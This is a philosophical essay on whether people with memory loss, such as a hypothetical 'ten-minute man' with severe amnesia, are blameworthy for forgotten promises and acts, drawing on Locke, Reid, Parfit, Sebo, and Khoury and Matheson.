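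Sifferd describes a Chicago trial in which a father's only defence was that he had forgotten. Bert, as she calls him, had custody of his children every other weekend. One Friday when he was due to have them, he flew to Las Vegas. The children, aged six and eight, let themselves into his apartment and stayed there alone until Monday morning, with very little food and no working landline. To convict him under Illinois law, the court had to find that he had "knowingly" left a child under twelve alone for at least a day. Bert's lawyer said that he hadn't known it was his weekend. The judge assumed that this was true but convicted him anyway, explaining that "the state of Illinois just doesn't let you forget to feed your kids", and sentenced him to probation.

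This is a strained reading of "knowingly", but Sifferd thinks the law is right to punish some lapses. People can arrange their lives so that they are less likely to forget, and the threat of punishment encourages them to do it. Without that threat, a parent might avoid buying a calendar in order to have an excuse. This is a good argument for punishing people like Bert, who could have used a calendar, but it gives no reason to punish somebody who couldn't have learned to use one.

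### What people think of forgetters

Most people seem closer to the judge's view than to that of Bert's lawyer. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. Under ordinary circumstances, saying "I forgot" increased the blame a person received. Participants tended to think that the forgetter could and should have prevented the failure, which helped explain the extra blame. They blamed forgetters less if the forgetter had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder. These findings suggest that the ten-minute man would hurt his case with his sister by saying "I forgot" but help it by saying he has amnesia.

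The earlier studies by Murray and colleagues examined stress and care. In the first two, a man named Randy promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake, but a phone call distracts him and he drives past the store. In the second study, he has just learned either that he is losing his job or that he won't get a promotion that would have paid for a vacation. The story also specifies whether he cares about the cake. In the third study, he forgets to submit a travel form at work after hearing either that his father is in hospital with chest pain or that his brother can't come to a football game. The table gives partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in blame that each factor accounted for, leaving out variation due to the other factor.

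| Study | Participants | Stress | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the cake | 281 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 2: the cake, with a clearer story | 399 | 15.2% | 3.4% |
| 3: the travel form | 387 | 36.0% | 0.3% (not significant) |

People blamed Randy less when he was under more stress, though they still held him somewhat responsible. In the first two studies, they also blamed him slightly less if he cared about the errand. The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that care made no difference to judgments of responsibility. Even in the third study, care had small effects on how guilty participants thought Randy should feel and how morally responsible they thought he was.

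Murray and colleagues take the results to favour theories that base responsibility on a person's capacities over theories that base it on what the person cares about. Stress makes it harder to use one's capacities, so it should reduce blame. But participants may instead have excused Randy because his father's chest pain deserved his attention more than a spare football ticket would have. Murray and colleagues reply to a similar objection that how much he cared about the errand should then have mattered more, but participants could easily have thought that a sick father outweighs any travel form.

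The ten-minute man's family already know that he forgets things, but it's not obvious whether they should blame him less because of it. In *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, Irving, Murray and colleagues told participants that someone who burned a cake or missed a bus stop was either forgetful or conscientious. This made no significant difference to blame overall. Their analysis suggests that two effects cancelled out. Participants blamed a forgetful person less because they thought he had less control over his wandering mind, but more because the lapse seemed to reflect a flaw in him. The second effect might well disappear if they knew that the forgetfulness came from a brain injury.

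These experiments measure how much people blame forgetters, but people can misjudge how much blame someone deserves. *Situational Dependence and Blame's Arrow* (Isserow 2024) argues that we are rather bad at detecting circumstances that excuse others, such as a looming deadline or trouble at home. The participants read about Randy's stress, but in real life his wife might know only that he came home without the ingredients. Hindsight may also distort judgments about whether someone could have prevented a lapse, because once a call is late, it is easy to think of setting an alarm. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the sister is likely to react than of whether her reaction is fair.

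### What someone with a short memory owes

Jill's case was difficult for tracing because she had no reason to distrust her memory. The ten-minute man has an excellent reason to distrust his if he knows about his injury. He will have forgotten the doctor who told him, but not being able to recall this morning is a strong clue. All five patients whom McCormick and colleagues tested knew that they had a memory problem. But WO believes every day that it is the day of his dental appointment. If the ten-minute man was under a similar illusion when he made the promise, he was as innocent as Jill in trusting his memory.

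If he does know, he owes his sister some precautions. Bernecker thinks the number of precautions someone should take depends on the relationship and on how much harm forgetting would do. People should work harder to remember a partner's birthday than a distant relative's, and when a life is at stake they should check two or three times. For a call to a sister, an alarm with a short message is enough, and it takes less than a minute to set. An alarm would not be enough for a baby in a car, because the baby's life would depend on one battery. Someone or something besides him should also be safeguarding the baby.

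He should also write the promise down while his sister is still on the line, because if she talks for another quarter of an hour, he may forget it before he hangs up. She could help by asking whether he has written it down. He could also promise less, for example by saying that he will ring if his alarm goes off and that she should ring him if she has heard nothing by ten past five.

A patient may know that he should use a diary but forget to, because remembering to use it usually depends on habit. The nineteen-year-old with the memory notebook had six months of intensive training. Before such training, a patient could sincerely intend to write everything down and still not do it. Blaming him would be unfair, and any complaint might be better directed at a health service that never offered to teach him.

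### Whether a notebook counts as his memory

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind. Carter (2024) retells their example in *The Person as Environmentally Integrated*. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so it is just as much a part of his mind. Clark later specified that the person must use such a resource reliably and typically, accept what it contains more or less automatically, and be able to get at it easily when needed.

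Critics reply that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it, and that final control over what Otto does is in his head. Clark answers that the notebook has no beliefs by itself, and that the belief about 53rd Street belongs to the whole system of brain and notebook. Final control is also a poor test of what belongs to a mind, because Inga's stored memories don't make her decisions either.

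The ten-minute man's notebook probably meets Clark's conditions for the fraud, since he consults it at every step and believes what he reads. The notebook would help less with the call, because Otto already has a question when he opens his, whereas the man needs something to prompt him at five o'clock. An alarm with a message can prompt him if he keeps it within earshot and trusts the message. A carer can too, and can also notice that he is in the bath and try again later. But unlike a telephone, a carer who forgets or decides not to bother is responsible for that failure.

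Blame mostly doesn't depend on whether the notebook is part of the man's mind. Suppose somebody tears out the page with the promise on it. That person has damaged the man's memory if the notebook is part of his mind, or his property if it is only a tool. Either way, the man isn't to blame for the missed call. But if he carelessly leaves the notebook on a bus, he is at fault on either view.

Carter instead uses the idea of extended minds to argue that people with dementia remain persons. On Carter's account, a person is anyone who belongs, through relationships with others, to a shared environment into which people extend their minds. Belonging requires only a minimal capacity to relate to other people, so failing memory doesn't threaten it. Being a person in this sense doesn't make someone blameworthy, since a newborn baby would presumably qualify too. But it is a reason not to excuse people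 too readily. In an international survey that Carter discusses, many people with dementia said that others had taken away their rights and responsibilities. One respondent was shunned after trying to help prepare and serve a meal. If an alarm would let the ten-minute man keep his promises, his sister may show him more respect by expecting him to set one than by never expecting a call.

### The call at five o'clock

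Suppose at four o'clock the man wrote "promised to ring sister" and set an alarm, but his phone broke. He took reasonable care, and his sister can be disappointed without blaming him. Murray and colleagues suggest testing whether people blame someone less when a reminder device fails, and the later finding about effort suggests that they would. If he asked a dependable carer to remind him and the carer forgot, the carer deserves most of the blame. If the alarm went off and he read the message but kept watching television, he broke his promise as anyone else might.

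In the original case he made no note and set no alarm. He isn't to blame if he didn't know about his injury or had never learned to use reminders. If he knew and didn't bother, he is to blame for making a promise at four o'clock without giving himself a way to keep it. The fault is small, because little depended on the call, but his amnesia at five o'clock doesn't excuse it.

He ran a fraud for thirty days out of a notebook, so he evidently knows that he forgets things and knows what to do about it. His sister can't tell how he feels about her from his lapse at five o'clock, but what he chooses to write down is better evidence. If he records every form he sends to the insurer but never a promise to her, she has some reason to feel hurt.

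## Whether the later agent is the one who acted

Suppose the ten-minute man hits his neighbour at noon. The neighbour's wife sees it, and at one o'clock she asks the ten-minute man to explain himself. He remembers nothing about it, so he sincerely tells her that she has the wrong person.

She won't accept this, but he raises a real question. The chapter *Personal Identity and Quasi-Responsibility* (2000) observes that we don't seem to hold people responsible for what others do, or at least not in the way we hold them responsible for what they do themselves. If memory is what makes someone at one o'clock the same person as someone at noon, then the person she wants to hold responsible may be somebody else.

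### Locke and the drunkard

Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, defines a person as a thinking being that has reason and can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. It does this through consciousness of what it has thought and done, so a person's identity extends only as far back as that consciousness. Locke calls "person" a "forensic" term, meaning that we use it to assign acts to people and to decide who deserves reward or punishment.

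Locke distinguishes the person from the man, by which he means the living human animal. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought with it the consciousness of the prince's past life, the resulting person would look like the cobbler but be accountable only for what the prince had done. One body could also house two persons. If Socrates awake and Socrates asleep shared no consciousness, Locke thinks punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeping one's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did.

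On this view, the ten-minute man remains the person who struck the blow only until about ten past twelve. At one o'clock he is still the same man but no longer the same person, because he can never recover the memory. Locke asks how punishing someone for an act he could have no consciousness of would differ from creating him miserable. The question has some force, because if the man went to prison for the blow, he would experience the sentence as something that had simply happened to him.

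Locke considers the objection that courts punish a drunkard for what he did even if he never remembers it. He explains this by saying that courts can't tell real forgetting from pretended, not by saying that the drunkard is the same person drunk and sober. Witnesses can prove that the drunkard did it, but he can't prove that he has no consciousness of it. Locke thinks it reasonable to expect that on the Day of Judgment, when nobody can hide anything, no one will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

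This explanation would not justify punishing the ten-minute man, because his doctors can prove that he forgets. A court that accepted both Locke's theory and the medical evidence would have to let him go whenever he hit someone and avoided arrest for ten minutes.

It also doesn't fit what courts now do. Locke says the law punishes both the sleepwalker and the drunkard, and for the same reason. Thompson, in *Attributing Responsibility to the Narrative Self*, describes the case of Kenneth Parks, a Toronto man who got up one morning in 1987, drove 23 kilometres and stabbed his mother-in-law to death. A jury accepted that he had been sleepwalking and acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992. A drunkard who says only that he can't remember has no such defence. Like the driver who had a seizure, a sleepwalker is excused because of his condition when he acted.

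Some scholars read Locke as saying that people make past acts their own by claiming them. If so, the ten-minute man could become the person who struck the blow by reading about it in his own handwriting and owning up to it. Beck (2013), in *Am I My Brother's Keeper?*, argues that this reading overlooks a change in the meaning of "appropriating". Locke writes of consciousness "appropriating" acts to a person, and in the seventeenth century the word could mean attributing something to its proper owner, not only taking it for oneself. On Beck's reading, owning up makes no difference, because an act belongs to someone only if consciousness links him to it.

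Beck also reports an argument by Shelley Weinberg about the Day of Judgment. People forget some of what they did, so God might have to restore their memories before judging them. To give each memory back to the right person, God would need to know whose it was without relying on what that person now recalls. If something other than present recall determines whose memory it was, the ten-minute man might be the person who struck the blow, whatever he remembers at one o'clock.

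### Reid's officer

The best-known objection to Locke comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be a brave officer and takes an enemy standard in his first campaign, and at that time he still remembers the flogging. Late in life he becomes a general. He remembers taking the standard, but he has completely forgotten the flogging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains how this leads to a contradiction:

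1. The officer remembers the flogging, so on Locke's view he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers taking the standard, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy.
4. But the general can't remember the flogging, so on Locke's view he is not the boy.

Reid's example spans a lifetime, but the same problem arises for the ten-minute man within sixteen minutes. At 12:08 he remembers hitting his neighbour. At 12:16 he remembers what he was doing at 12:08, but he no longer remembers the blow. If being the same person depends on memory, the man at 12:16 is the same person as the man at 12:08, who is the same person as the one who hit the neighbour. Yet he is also not the person who hit the neighbour, because he doesn't remember doing it.

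Jonathan Bennett, who prepared a modernised edition of Reid, thinks the objection is uncharitable. Locke may have taken the third step for granted as elementary logic. In that case, someone would be the person who did an act if he remembers doing it, or if he remembers a time when he remembered it, and so on. Six or seven such links connect the ten-minute man at one o'clock to the man at noon.

This removes the contradiction, but it makes the man at one o'clock the person who struck the blow even though his consciousness doesn't reach back to it. Locke compared punishing someone in that position to creating him miserable. A chain made only of memories also breaks whenever the man sleeps. If he had dozed off for a quarter of an hour at half past twelve, he would no longer be the person who hit his neighbour, which is hard to believe.

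Reid held that memory gives us evidence of who we are but doesn't make us who we are. He pointed out that he knew who had given birth to him and who had nursed him, though he remembered neither event. Similarly, the wife's testimony would give the ten-minute man good evidence of something he did and has forgotten.

Reid also argued that if identity consisted in consciousness, which changes all the time, nobody would be the same person from one moment to the next and nobody would be responsible for anything. This objection is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity and ethics calls it a misunderstanding, because Locke needs only a relation of memory between the earlier and the later consciousness, not that the two be identical.

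### Butler's circle and quasi-memory

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and philosopher, had already accused Locke of arguing in a circle. Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), compares memory with knowledge. Nobody can know something unless it is already true, so knowing it can't be what makes it true. In the same way, being conscious that one is the same person presupposes that one is. (Ayers points out that Leibniz had said much the same earlier.) Spelled out in terms of memory, the argument goes roughly like this:

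1. A person can seem to remember doing something that somebody else did.
2. He really remembers doing it only if he is the person who did it.
3. So to tell whether he really remembers, we must already know what makes him the same person.
4. So memory can't be what makes him the same person.

For example, the neighbour's brother might hear the story of the blow so often that he comes to picture his own fist landing. We would say that he doesn't remember striking the blow, because he didn't strike it. We are then relying on an idea of who struck it that doesn't come from his memory.

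Butler concludes that forgetting "can make no Alteration in the Truth of past Matter of Fact". The living being who answers the door is the same one who threw the punch, so he did it even if he has forgotten.

Most philosophers who sympathise with Locke have accepted that Butler had a point and have tried to repair the theory. The usual repair uses the idea of quasi-memory, which Sydney Shoemaker (not the David Shoemaker who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility) introduced in *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970). A quasi-memory is just like a memory except that the experience may have been someone else's. On Derek Parfit's later definition, quoted in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, I have a quasi-memory of an experience if I seem to remember having it, someone did have it, and my apparent memory depends on it in the right causal way. The definition doesn't specify who had the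 experience, so using it to explain identity isn't circular. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences, and as far as we know, no other quasi-memories exist.

The philosopher John McDowell has argued that the newer theories are still open to an objection like Butler's. *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument. If the newer theories do avoid the objection, they have a consequence that matters more for people with amnesia than the circularity Butler objected to.

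Imagine that at five past twelve a surgeon copies the man's memory of the blow into his sister's brain. At one o'clock she can recall the insult, the anger and the feel of the neighbour's jaw, while her brother recalls nothing. Nobody would think of arresting the sister. Roache (2006) explains that someone with a quasi-memory of an act can infer that somebody did it, but not that she did. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone receives another person's memory of walking in Antarctica and plainly doesn't become that person.

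So a single memory of an act, however vivid, doesn't make someone the person who did it. The sister has the memory and her brother doesn't, but she lacks nearly everything else that connects him to the man at noon, such as his temper, his opinion of the neighbour and his plans for the afternoon.

A quasi-memory is a present mental state that an earlier one caused in the right way. A belief that lasts from one day to the next and an act that carries out yesterday's intention depend on earlier mental states in a similar way, so it's hard to see why a theory of identity should use one of these links and ignore the others. Philosophers in Locke's tradition therefore added intentions, beliefs, desires and similarity of character to memory, partly because they found it hard to believe that a person who gets amnesia stops existing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) says that memory of experiences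 is not a plausible criterion of identity on its own, though it can be part of one.

### Half the connections

Parfit's theory uses both psychological connectedness (the direct links) and psychological continuity (the overlapping chain). The University of Kentucky course handout *PHI 350 Parfit* explains that only continuity is transitive, meaning that if it joins A to B and B to C, it also joins A to C. The general can therefore have direct links to the officer, and the officer to the boy, even when the general has few or none to the boy.

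Parfit counts two people at different times as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct connections as nearly anyone has from one day to the next. Suppose a bank clerk steals from her employer at thirty, and 90 per cent of her connections survive each year. After *n* years, the share of her original connections that remains is 0.9ⁿ.

| Years since the theft | Direct connections to the thief | Direct connections to the year before |
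|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 90% |
| 6 | 53% | 90% |
| 7 | 48% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |

During the seventh year she stops being strongly connected to the thief. But each year she keeps 90 per cent of her connections to herself a year earlier, so the chain never breaks. On the usual psychological theory of identity, she is still the person who stole the money, even twenty years later. Real connections don't fade at a steady rate. She will forget most of her breakfasts within a week, but she may never forget how to speak. Nobody knows how to count these connections, either. Whether she also becomes less blameworthy as the figures in the second column fall is a separate question.

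An hour is a short time by this measure. The ten-minute man has lost about fifty minutes of memories that most people would still have, including the memory of the blow. Nearly all of his beliefs, desires, habits and knowledge are the same as they were at noon, so he is strongly connected to the man who threw the punch, and a nap wouldn't change that. He might change more slowly than other people over the years, since people often change because of things they remember.

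The fraud is more complicated, because the notebook provides some of the links. On the thirtieth day the man carries out an intention he formed on the first day, but it reached him through the notebook. According to Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Parfit thinks that what matters is connectedness and continuity "with any cause", so a notebook could provide the links as well as a brain could. The employee who takes over her predecessor's notes for cheating customers also carries out an intention that reached her on paper, but she shares only a plan with her predecessor. The ten-minute man also shares a character and a lifetime of beliefs with the man who posted the first form, so by Parfit's standard he is the same person on the thirtieth day.

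Eric Olson and others hold a simpler view that gives the same answer. They say that each of us is essentially a living human animal and lasts as long as that animal does. The neighbour's wife recognised the man by his face, without counting psychological connections. The usual objection is an imaginary operation in which a criminal's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, is moved into another body. The person who wakes up remembers the crime and looks forward to getting away with it. On the biological view he isn't the criminal, which is hard to believe. David DeGrazia, who defends the view, admits that such cases are a problem for it but replies that they don't arise in the world as we know it. The ten-minute man has had no such operation. At one o'clock he has the same body, the same brain and nearly all the same psychology, and lacks only the direct memory that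 Locke required.

Marya Schechtman thinks that psychological theories lost something important when they stopped requiring direct memory. As Beck reports the objection, a chain of overlapping connections can explain why an act happened because of someone, but not why it is that person's fault. Someone who has forgotten a whole period of his life is no more aware of it than if his body were his only connection to it. Schechtman herself holds that an act is mine if I understand it as mine, because it fits intelligibly into the story of my life. The ten-minute man could probably meet this condition once the neighbour's wife had told him what happened, since he knows that he has a temper and that the neighbour can be rude.

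Beck replies that a theory of identity doesn't have to explain responsibility. Every electron has a particular spin, but an account of what makes something the same electron over time needn't mention it. Similarly, only a person can be responsible, but it doesn't follow that whatever makes someone the same person also makes him responsible. This seems right, because whether the blow was the man's fault depends on what he knew, intended and controlled at noon. Identity only settles whether the man at the door is the one whose knowledge and intentions matter.

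### Responsibility without identity

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility requires identity. In *Personal Identity and Practical Concerns* (2007), David Shoemaker questions the usual assumptions about how identity relates to our practical concerns. He suggests that responsibility, compensation and concern for one's own future might relate to it in different ways. In *Responsibility without Identity* (2012), he rejects the identity requirement for responsibility altogether. On his view, the act must be the person's own, and an act can be someone's own even if he isn't identical to the person who did it.

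An imaginary case that Parfit made famous shows why anyone would separate the two. Suppose a surgeon divides the bank clerk's brain and puts each half into a new body. Two people wake up, and both have her character, remember the theft and intend to spend the money. They can't both be identical to her, since they would then be identical to each other. Theories of identity usually avoid this result by requiring that only one later person be continuous with the earlier one, so neither of the two is the clerk. If responsibility required identity, she could escape all blame by dividing. It seems more sensible to say that both of them are responsible for the theft. (Something like this may really happen with AI models, which can run as many copies at once.)

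If an act is someone's own because it came from cares and commitments he still has, the blow is as much the ten-minute man's own at one o'clock as it was at noon, since what he cares about hasn't changed. If he hit his neighbour on a whim that didn't reflect his character, it is less clear that the blow is still his own in this sense.

On Thompson's account, people become continuing selves by accepting responsibility for past acts and making commitments for the future, whereas the usual view is that they must first continue to exist before they can be responsible for what they did. His example is someone who borrows $20 from a stranger, promises to repay it, and hands over the cash the next day, saying "I'm the one". The ten-minute man could say the same about the blow once he had heard about it. But Thompson also claims that nobody can be bound by a promise if he believes that he isn't,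 which would let a debtor escape a debt by believing he wasn't bound to repay it. If that were true of all responsibility, the ten-minute man could escape blame by refusing to believe his neighbour's wife.

### Agents that last for seconds

Sebo allows for much shorter-lived agents than any of these theories do. He accepts that a person lasts for years but supposes, for the sake of argument, that each person becomes a new agent every four to eight seconds. He takes the figure from American presidential administrations, which govern one country in turn, for four or eight years each. The exact length doesn't matter to him. On this assumption, between 450 and 900 agents come and go in the ten-minute man's body between noon and one o'clock. One or two of them threw the punch. The agent who opens the door didn't throw it, so he isn't directly to blame for it.

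Sebo then points out that we already hold people responsible in several ways for things they didn't do. The first is complicity, where people who act on a shared intention form a collective agent and each is responsible for taking part. When a group builds a house, one member may pay for it while another lays the foundation, and they may act at different times and for different reasons. They don't even have to know they share the intention, as long as it best explains what they do. Sebo leaves open whether each member is to blame for the whole project, their own contribution or something in between.

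Complicity fits the fraud well. Each brief agent who opens the notebook joins a project that earlier agents began, much as a builder arrives on site and reads the plans. The agent who posts the last form is therefore complicit in a scheme that includes the first. The blow is different, because the intention behind it lasted only seconds. The agent who swung and the one whose fist landed could have shared that intention, but by one o'clock the man no longer has it and doesn't know he ever did.

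People can also be responsible indirectly, for the foreseeable results of what they do. If you hand a gun to someone who you should realise will shoot somebody, you are to blame for handing it over, though less than the person who fires it. An agent can be indirectly responsible only for later acts, since an agent at one o'clock can't have caused a blow at noon. Sebo avoids this problem by treating agents who share intentions as one collective that extends over time. If the man had spent the morning looking for a quarrel and were still looking for one at one o'clock, the agent at the door would belong to the collective that let the blow happen.

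We may also criticise people for their character, even when they have done nothing wrong. Sebo imagines identical twins with the same beliefs, desires and habits, who each decide to drive home drunk one night. One gets home safely and the other kills a child. The lucky twin isn't to blame for the death, but his family can reasonably ask what his twin's act reveals about him. We can criticise the man at one o'clock in the same way, because he has the temper that led to the blow and would very likely do it again.

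The remaining ground is liability, which can arise without fault. It can come from a commitment. A president may owe an apology for a war an earlier president started, and parents may have to apologise for a window their child broke. It can also come from a benefit, as when someone inherits money and later discovers it came from selling drugs. The ten-minute man gained nothing from the blow, but he would have to repay the insurer because the money from the fraud is in his account. He also has commitments as a neighbour and a brother. Sebo thinks people couldn't keep up most worthwhile relationships without taking responsibility for what their earlier selves did.

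Sebo adds a kind of liability that he admits we don't normally call responsibility. We are sometimes justified in harming innocent people as a by-product of punishing guilty ones. Courts accept that they will occasionally convict the wrong person, and a woman who leaves a bad husband may hurt her children. Likewise, it is very hard to punish one of a person's temporal selves without harming the others.

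This last ground works less well for the blow. If the guilty agent lasted only a few seconds, nobody can punish him at one o'clock, so harming the man at the door can't be a by-product of punishing him. Sebo could reply that the guilty agent is a collective that still exists, the hot-tempered self that comes out whenever somebody insults the man. But that reply depends on the man's character, and it wouldn't work for someone who lost his temper only once.

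Sebo returns to the presidents to explain why most people are responsible for most of their past. An administration has so little time that it can achieve almost nothing without continuing some of what earlier ones began. An agent that lasts only a few seconds is under even more pressure to do so. Sebo concludes that physical and psychological continuity matter because they make complicity, shared character and commitments more likely, and that these moral relations are what make us responsible.

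He tests this on three versions of a man who cheats on his wife. In the first, the man is always half hoping for an affair, has one, lies about it and would do it again. He is fully responsible for it when he gets home. In the second, this side of him comes out only in bars. Afterwards his normal self feels terrible but covers up the affair, so he is complicit in the cover-up but not the affair. In the third, a trip to Las Vegas brings out a side he never knew he had, and he goes home and confesses. His normal self isn't complicit in anything, but he is still open to some criticism and owes his wife an apology and amends.

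At one o'clock the ten-minute man falls somewhere between these versions. Unlike the man in Las Vegas, he knows he has a violent side, but he hasn't confessed or covered anything up because he doesn't know there is anything to confess. The neighbour's wife then tells him about the blow. If he believes her and still denies it to the police, he becomes complicit in hiding it, although he never remembers striking it.

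### In defence of identity

Sebo's argument shows that some responsibility for a past agent's actions would remain after the loss of identity with that agent, but it's less clear that what remains is enough. Suppose the ten-minute man has an identical twin with exactly the same temper, who spent the morning at the dentist. The neighbour's wife could criticise the twin's character as well. If the twin had promised to answer for his brother's behaviour, he might owe her an apology too. But she can complain that the man at the door hit her husband, which she can't say of his twin. Someone who thinks that responsibility requires identity can explain this difference easily. Sebo has to explain it by the ways a man is more closely connected to his earlier selves than to a twin, and those connections are rather weak when the blow was sudden and unplanned.

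Sebo says that defenders of identity also have a problem, because they can't explain why the three unfaithful husbands seem responsible to different degrees. They could reply that each husband is the same man throughout, but that other conditions for responsibility are partly missing. For example, a man with depression who misses important meetings may not be fully autonomous at the time. Sebo doubts that this reply will work for the husbands unless philosophers invent many more conditions. But the familiar conditions seem to explain much of the difference. The man in Las Vegas acted out of character, couldn't have foreseen it and told the truth afterwards. People ordinarily count these facts in someone's favour without supposing that somebody else had the affair.

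The divided bank clerk is a harder case. Köhler (2021), in *Moral Responsibility Without Personal Identity?*, argues that such cases threaten the identity requirement only if we assume reductionism, the view that identity consists in other facts, such as psychological continuity. He takes this as a sign that our concept of personal identity isn't reductionist. Butler and Reid would have agreed, since they thought identity was simple and indefinable. Köhler accepts that their kind of view has serious problems, and proposes instead that the concept has a function other than describing how things are. If he is right, calling the man at the door the one who did it may already be, in part, a way of treating him as responsible for it. We wouldn't first discover some further fact about him and then decide whether to blame him.

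Whether or not Köhler's proposal is right, people with amnesia seem to think of their past acts in terms of identity, as everyone else does. If the ten-minute man believes his neighbour's wife, he might say, "I don't remember it, but if I did that, I'm sorry." A father can apologise for a window his son broke, but he wouldn't say "if I did that". The man's apology makes sense only because he thinks he may be the one who threw the punch.

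## Whether blame lasts when memory and character are gone

Suppose the ten-minute man accepts that he is the person who hit his neighbour. He may still wonder whether it is fair to blame him for something he can't remember. Someone else might remember an old crime in detail but have changed so much that he can hardly believe he committed it. Each man is the person who did the act, but he may no longer deserve the blame he deserved at the time.

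Many philosophers have assumed that blame lasts as long as the person does. Some of them imagine a permanent moral ledger of everyone's good and bad deeds. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson suspect that this assumption is appealing partly because of a much weaker claim that nobody disputes.

### Two senses of "forever"

Khoury and Matheson reject the claim that a woman who is to blame for a theft stays exactly as blameworthy for it at every later time, so long as she is the same person. They accept that blameworthiness is forever in a trivial sense, since it will always be true that she was to blame when she committed the theft. But it doesn't follow that she is still as blameworthy years later, just as it doesn't follow from her having been a fast swimmer at twenty that she is still fast at ninety.

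Their argument relies on how little the leading theories of identity require. Neither the survival of the same human animal nor an unbroken chain of psychological connections guarantees that any of a person's distinctive beliefs, desires or intentions will last. So if identity alone preserved blame, someone could still be fully to blame for a terrible act no matter how much she had changed since.

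In one of Khoury and Matheson's two examples, Brian does something wrong and then suffers severe brain damage in a car accident. He is still Brian on either theory, but he now has the mental capacities of a two-year-old. Khoury and Matheson think that someone who is no longer capable of moral action can't be to blame for anything. This doesn't excuse the ten-minute man, who understands right and wrong as well as he ever did.

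Khoury and Matheson's other example, Leon, is mentally competent throughout. At thirty he is a ruthless conquistador who drinks from a well on an island where people commonly live past 500, and he massacres the island's native inhabitants. He changes gradually, as everyone does, until at 530 he has exactly the mind of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. They conclude that he is no longer blameworthy, because they think blaming someone partly means attributing a flaw to him, and a saint doesn't have one.

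They accept that a victim might reasonably blame Leon anyway, but only as a friend might reasonably blame you for a rumour you didn't spread if all the evidence pointed to you. This comparison is strained because the friend is wrong about who spread the rumour, whereas the victim is right about who carried out the massacre and might also know all about Leon's later saintliness.

Leon has also lost his memory of the deed and the character behind it, so the example can't show which loss matters. Khoury and Matheson argue that he is still the same man according to both leading theories of identity, though many people's first reaction is probably that he has become somebody else. They add that if his identity did end between the ages of 30 and 530, it would have to end at a particular moment, when a tiny change would take him from fully blameworthy to blameless.

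### Putting numbers on it

Khoury and Matheson propose that how blameworthy someone is for a past act depends on how far the relevant parts of their psychology have lasted. The bank clerk from the discussion of identity had kept 48 per cent of her direct connections to the thief seven years after the theft. Suppose that she was originally blameworthy to degree 10. The simplest way to turn their idea into a formula is

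*B*₂ = *B*₁ × *c*,

where *B*₁ is how blameworthy she was when she stole the money, *B*₂ is how blameworthy she is now, and *c* is the share of connections that remains. After seven years this gives 10 × 0.48 = 4.8. The philosopher Randolph Clarke, who thinks that blameworthiness is permanent, would still say 10.

| Years since the theft | Connectedness (*c*) | Blame, if proportional to *c* | Blame, if proportional to *c*² | Blame, if permanent |
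|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 10 |

Khoury and Matheson don't commit to either formula. They say that the relation may not be directly proportional, and that blame might stay level for years and then drop suddenly after a moral epiphany. They also leave open which connections are relevant. Khoury has suggested elsewhere that the relevant ones involve the mental states that produced the act. On this view, if the clerk stole out of greed and is as greedy as ever, the relevant *c* is 1 and she is still blameworthy to degree 10, however much else about her has changed. If she lost her greed in a week, her blame could fall almost to zero even if nearly everything else about her stayed the same. The overall figure of 0.48 may therefore be a poor measure of how much blame she deserves.

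Khoury and Matheson argue that a little charity work isn't enough to escape blame, because good deeds are only evidence of change. On their view, blame is reduced by a deep change in beliefs, desires and concerns, which nobody can bring about just by deciding to. They cite a 2016 study of personality between the ages of 14 and 77, which suggests that many people change significantly over a lifetime.

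They also think uncertainty about such changes helps explain our mixed feelings when a quiet old man in Canada turns out to have been a Nazi guard half a century earlier. But I doubt certainty would remove those feelings. Even if we knew he had become gentle and tolerant, it would still matter that he had never answered to anybody for what he did.

### Clarke's reply

Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, defends permanent blameworthiness. (He is not the Andy Clark who thinks that a notebook can be part of someone's mind.) His main argument is short:

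1. Someone who is guilty of a moral offence remains guilty of it without end.
2. Anyone who is guilty of an offence is culpable for it, and so is to blame for it.
3. To be to blame for something is to be worthy of blame for it.
4. So anyone who is once blameworthy for an offence is always blameworthy for it.

Clarke concludes only that some possible instance of blame, held by somebody, would always be fitting. By blame he means an attitude of holding something against someone, which may be calm and need never be expressed. He doesn't think that wrongdoers deserve punishment forever, or that we should go on blaming them.

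Clarke thinks that Leon still has a flaw at age 530: he has committed mass murder. He acquired this flaw at thirty and keeps it however oblivious he becomes. Brian has the same kind of flaw. Perhaps only a moral agent can be blameworthy, but Clarke points out that this might require only that Brian was a moral agent when he acted, which he was.

Khoury and Matheson use "flaw" to mean a defect in what the person is like now, while Clarke uses it to mean a fact about the person's history. To choose between them, we have to know which of the two we attribute to people when we blame them.

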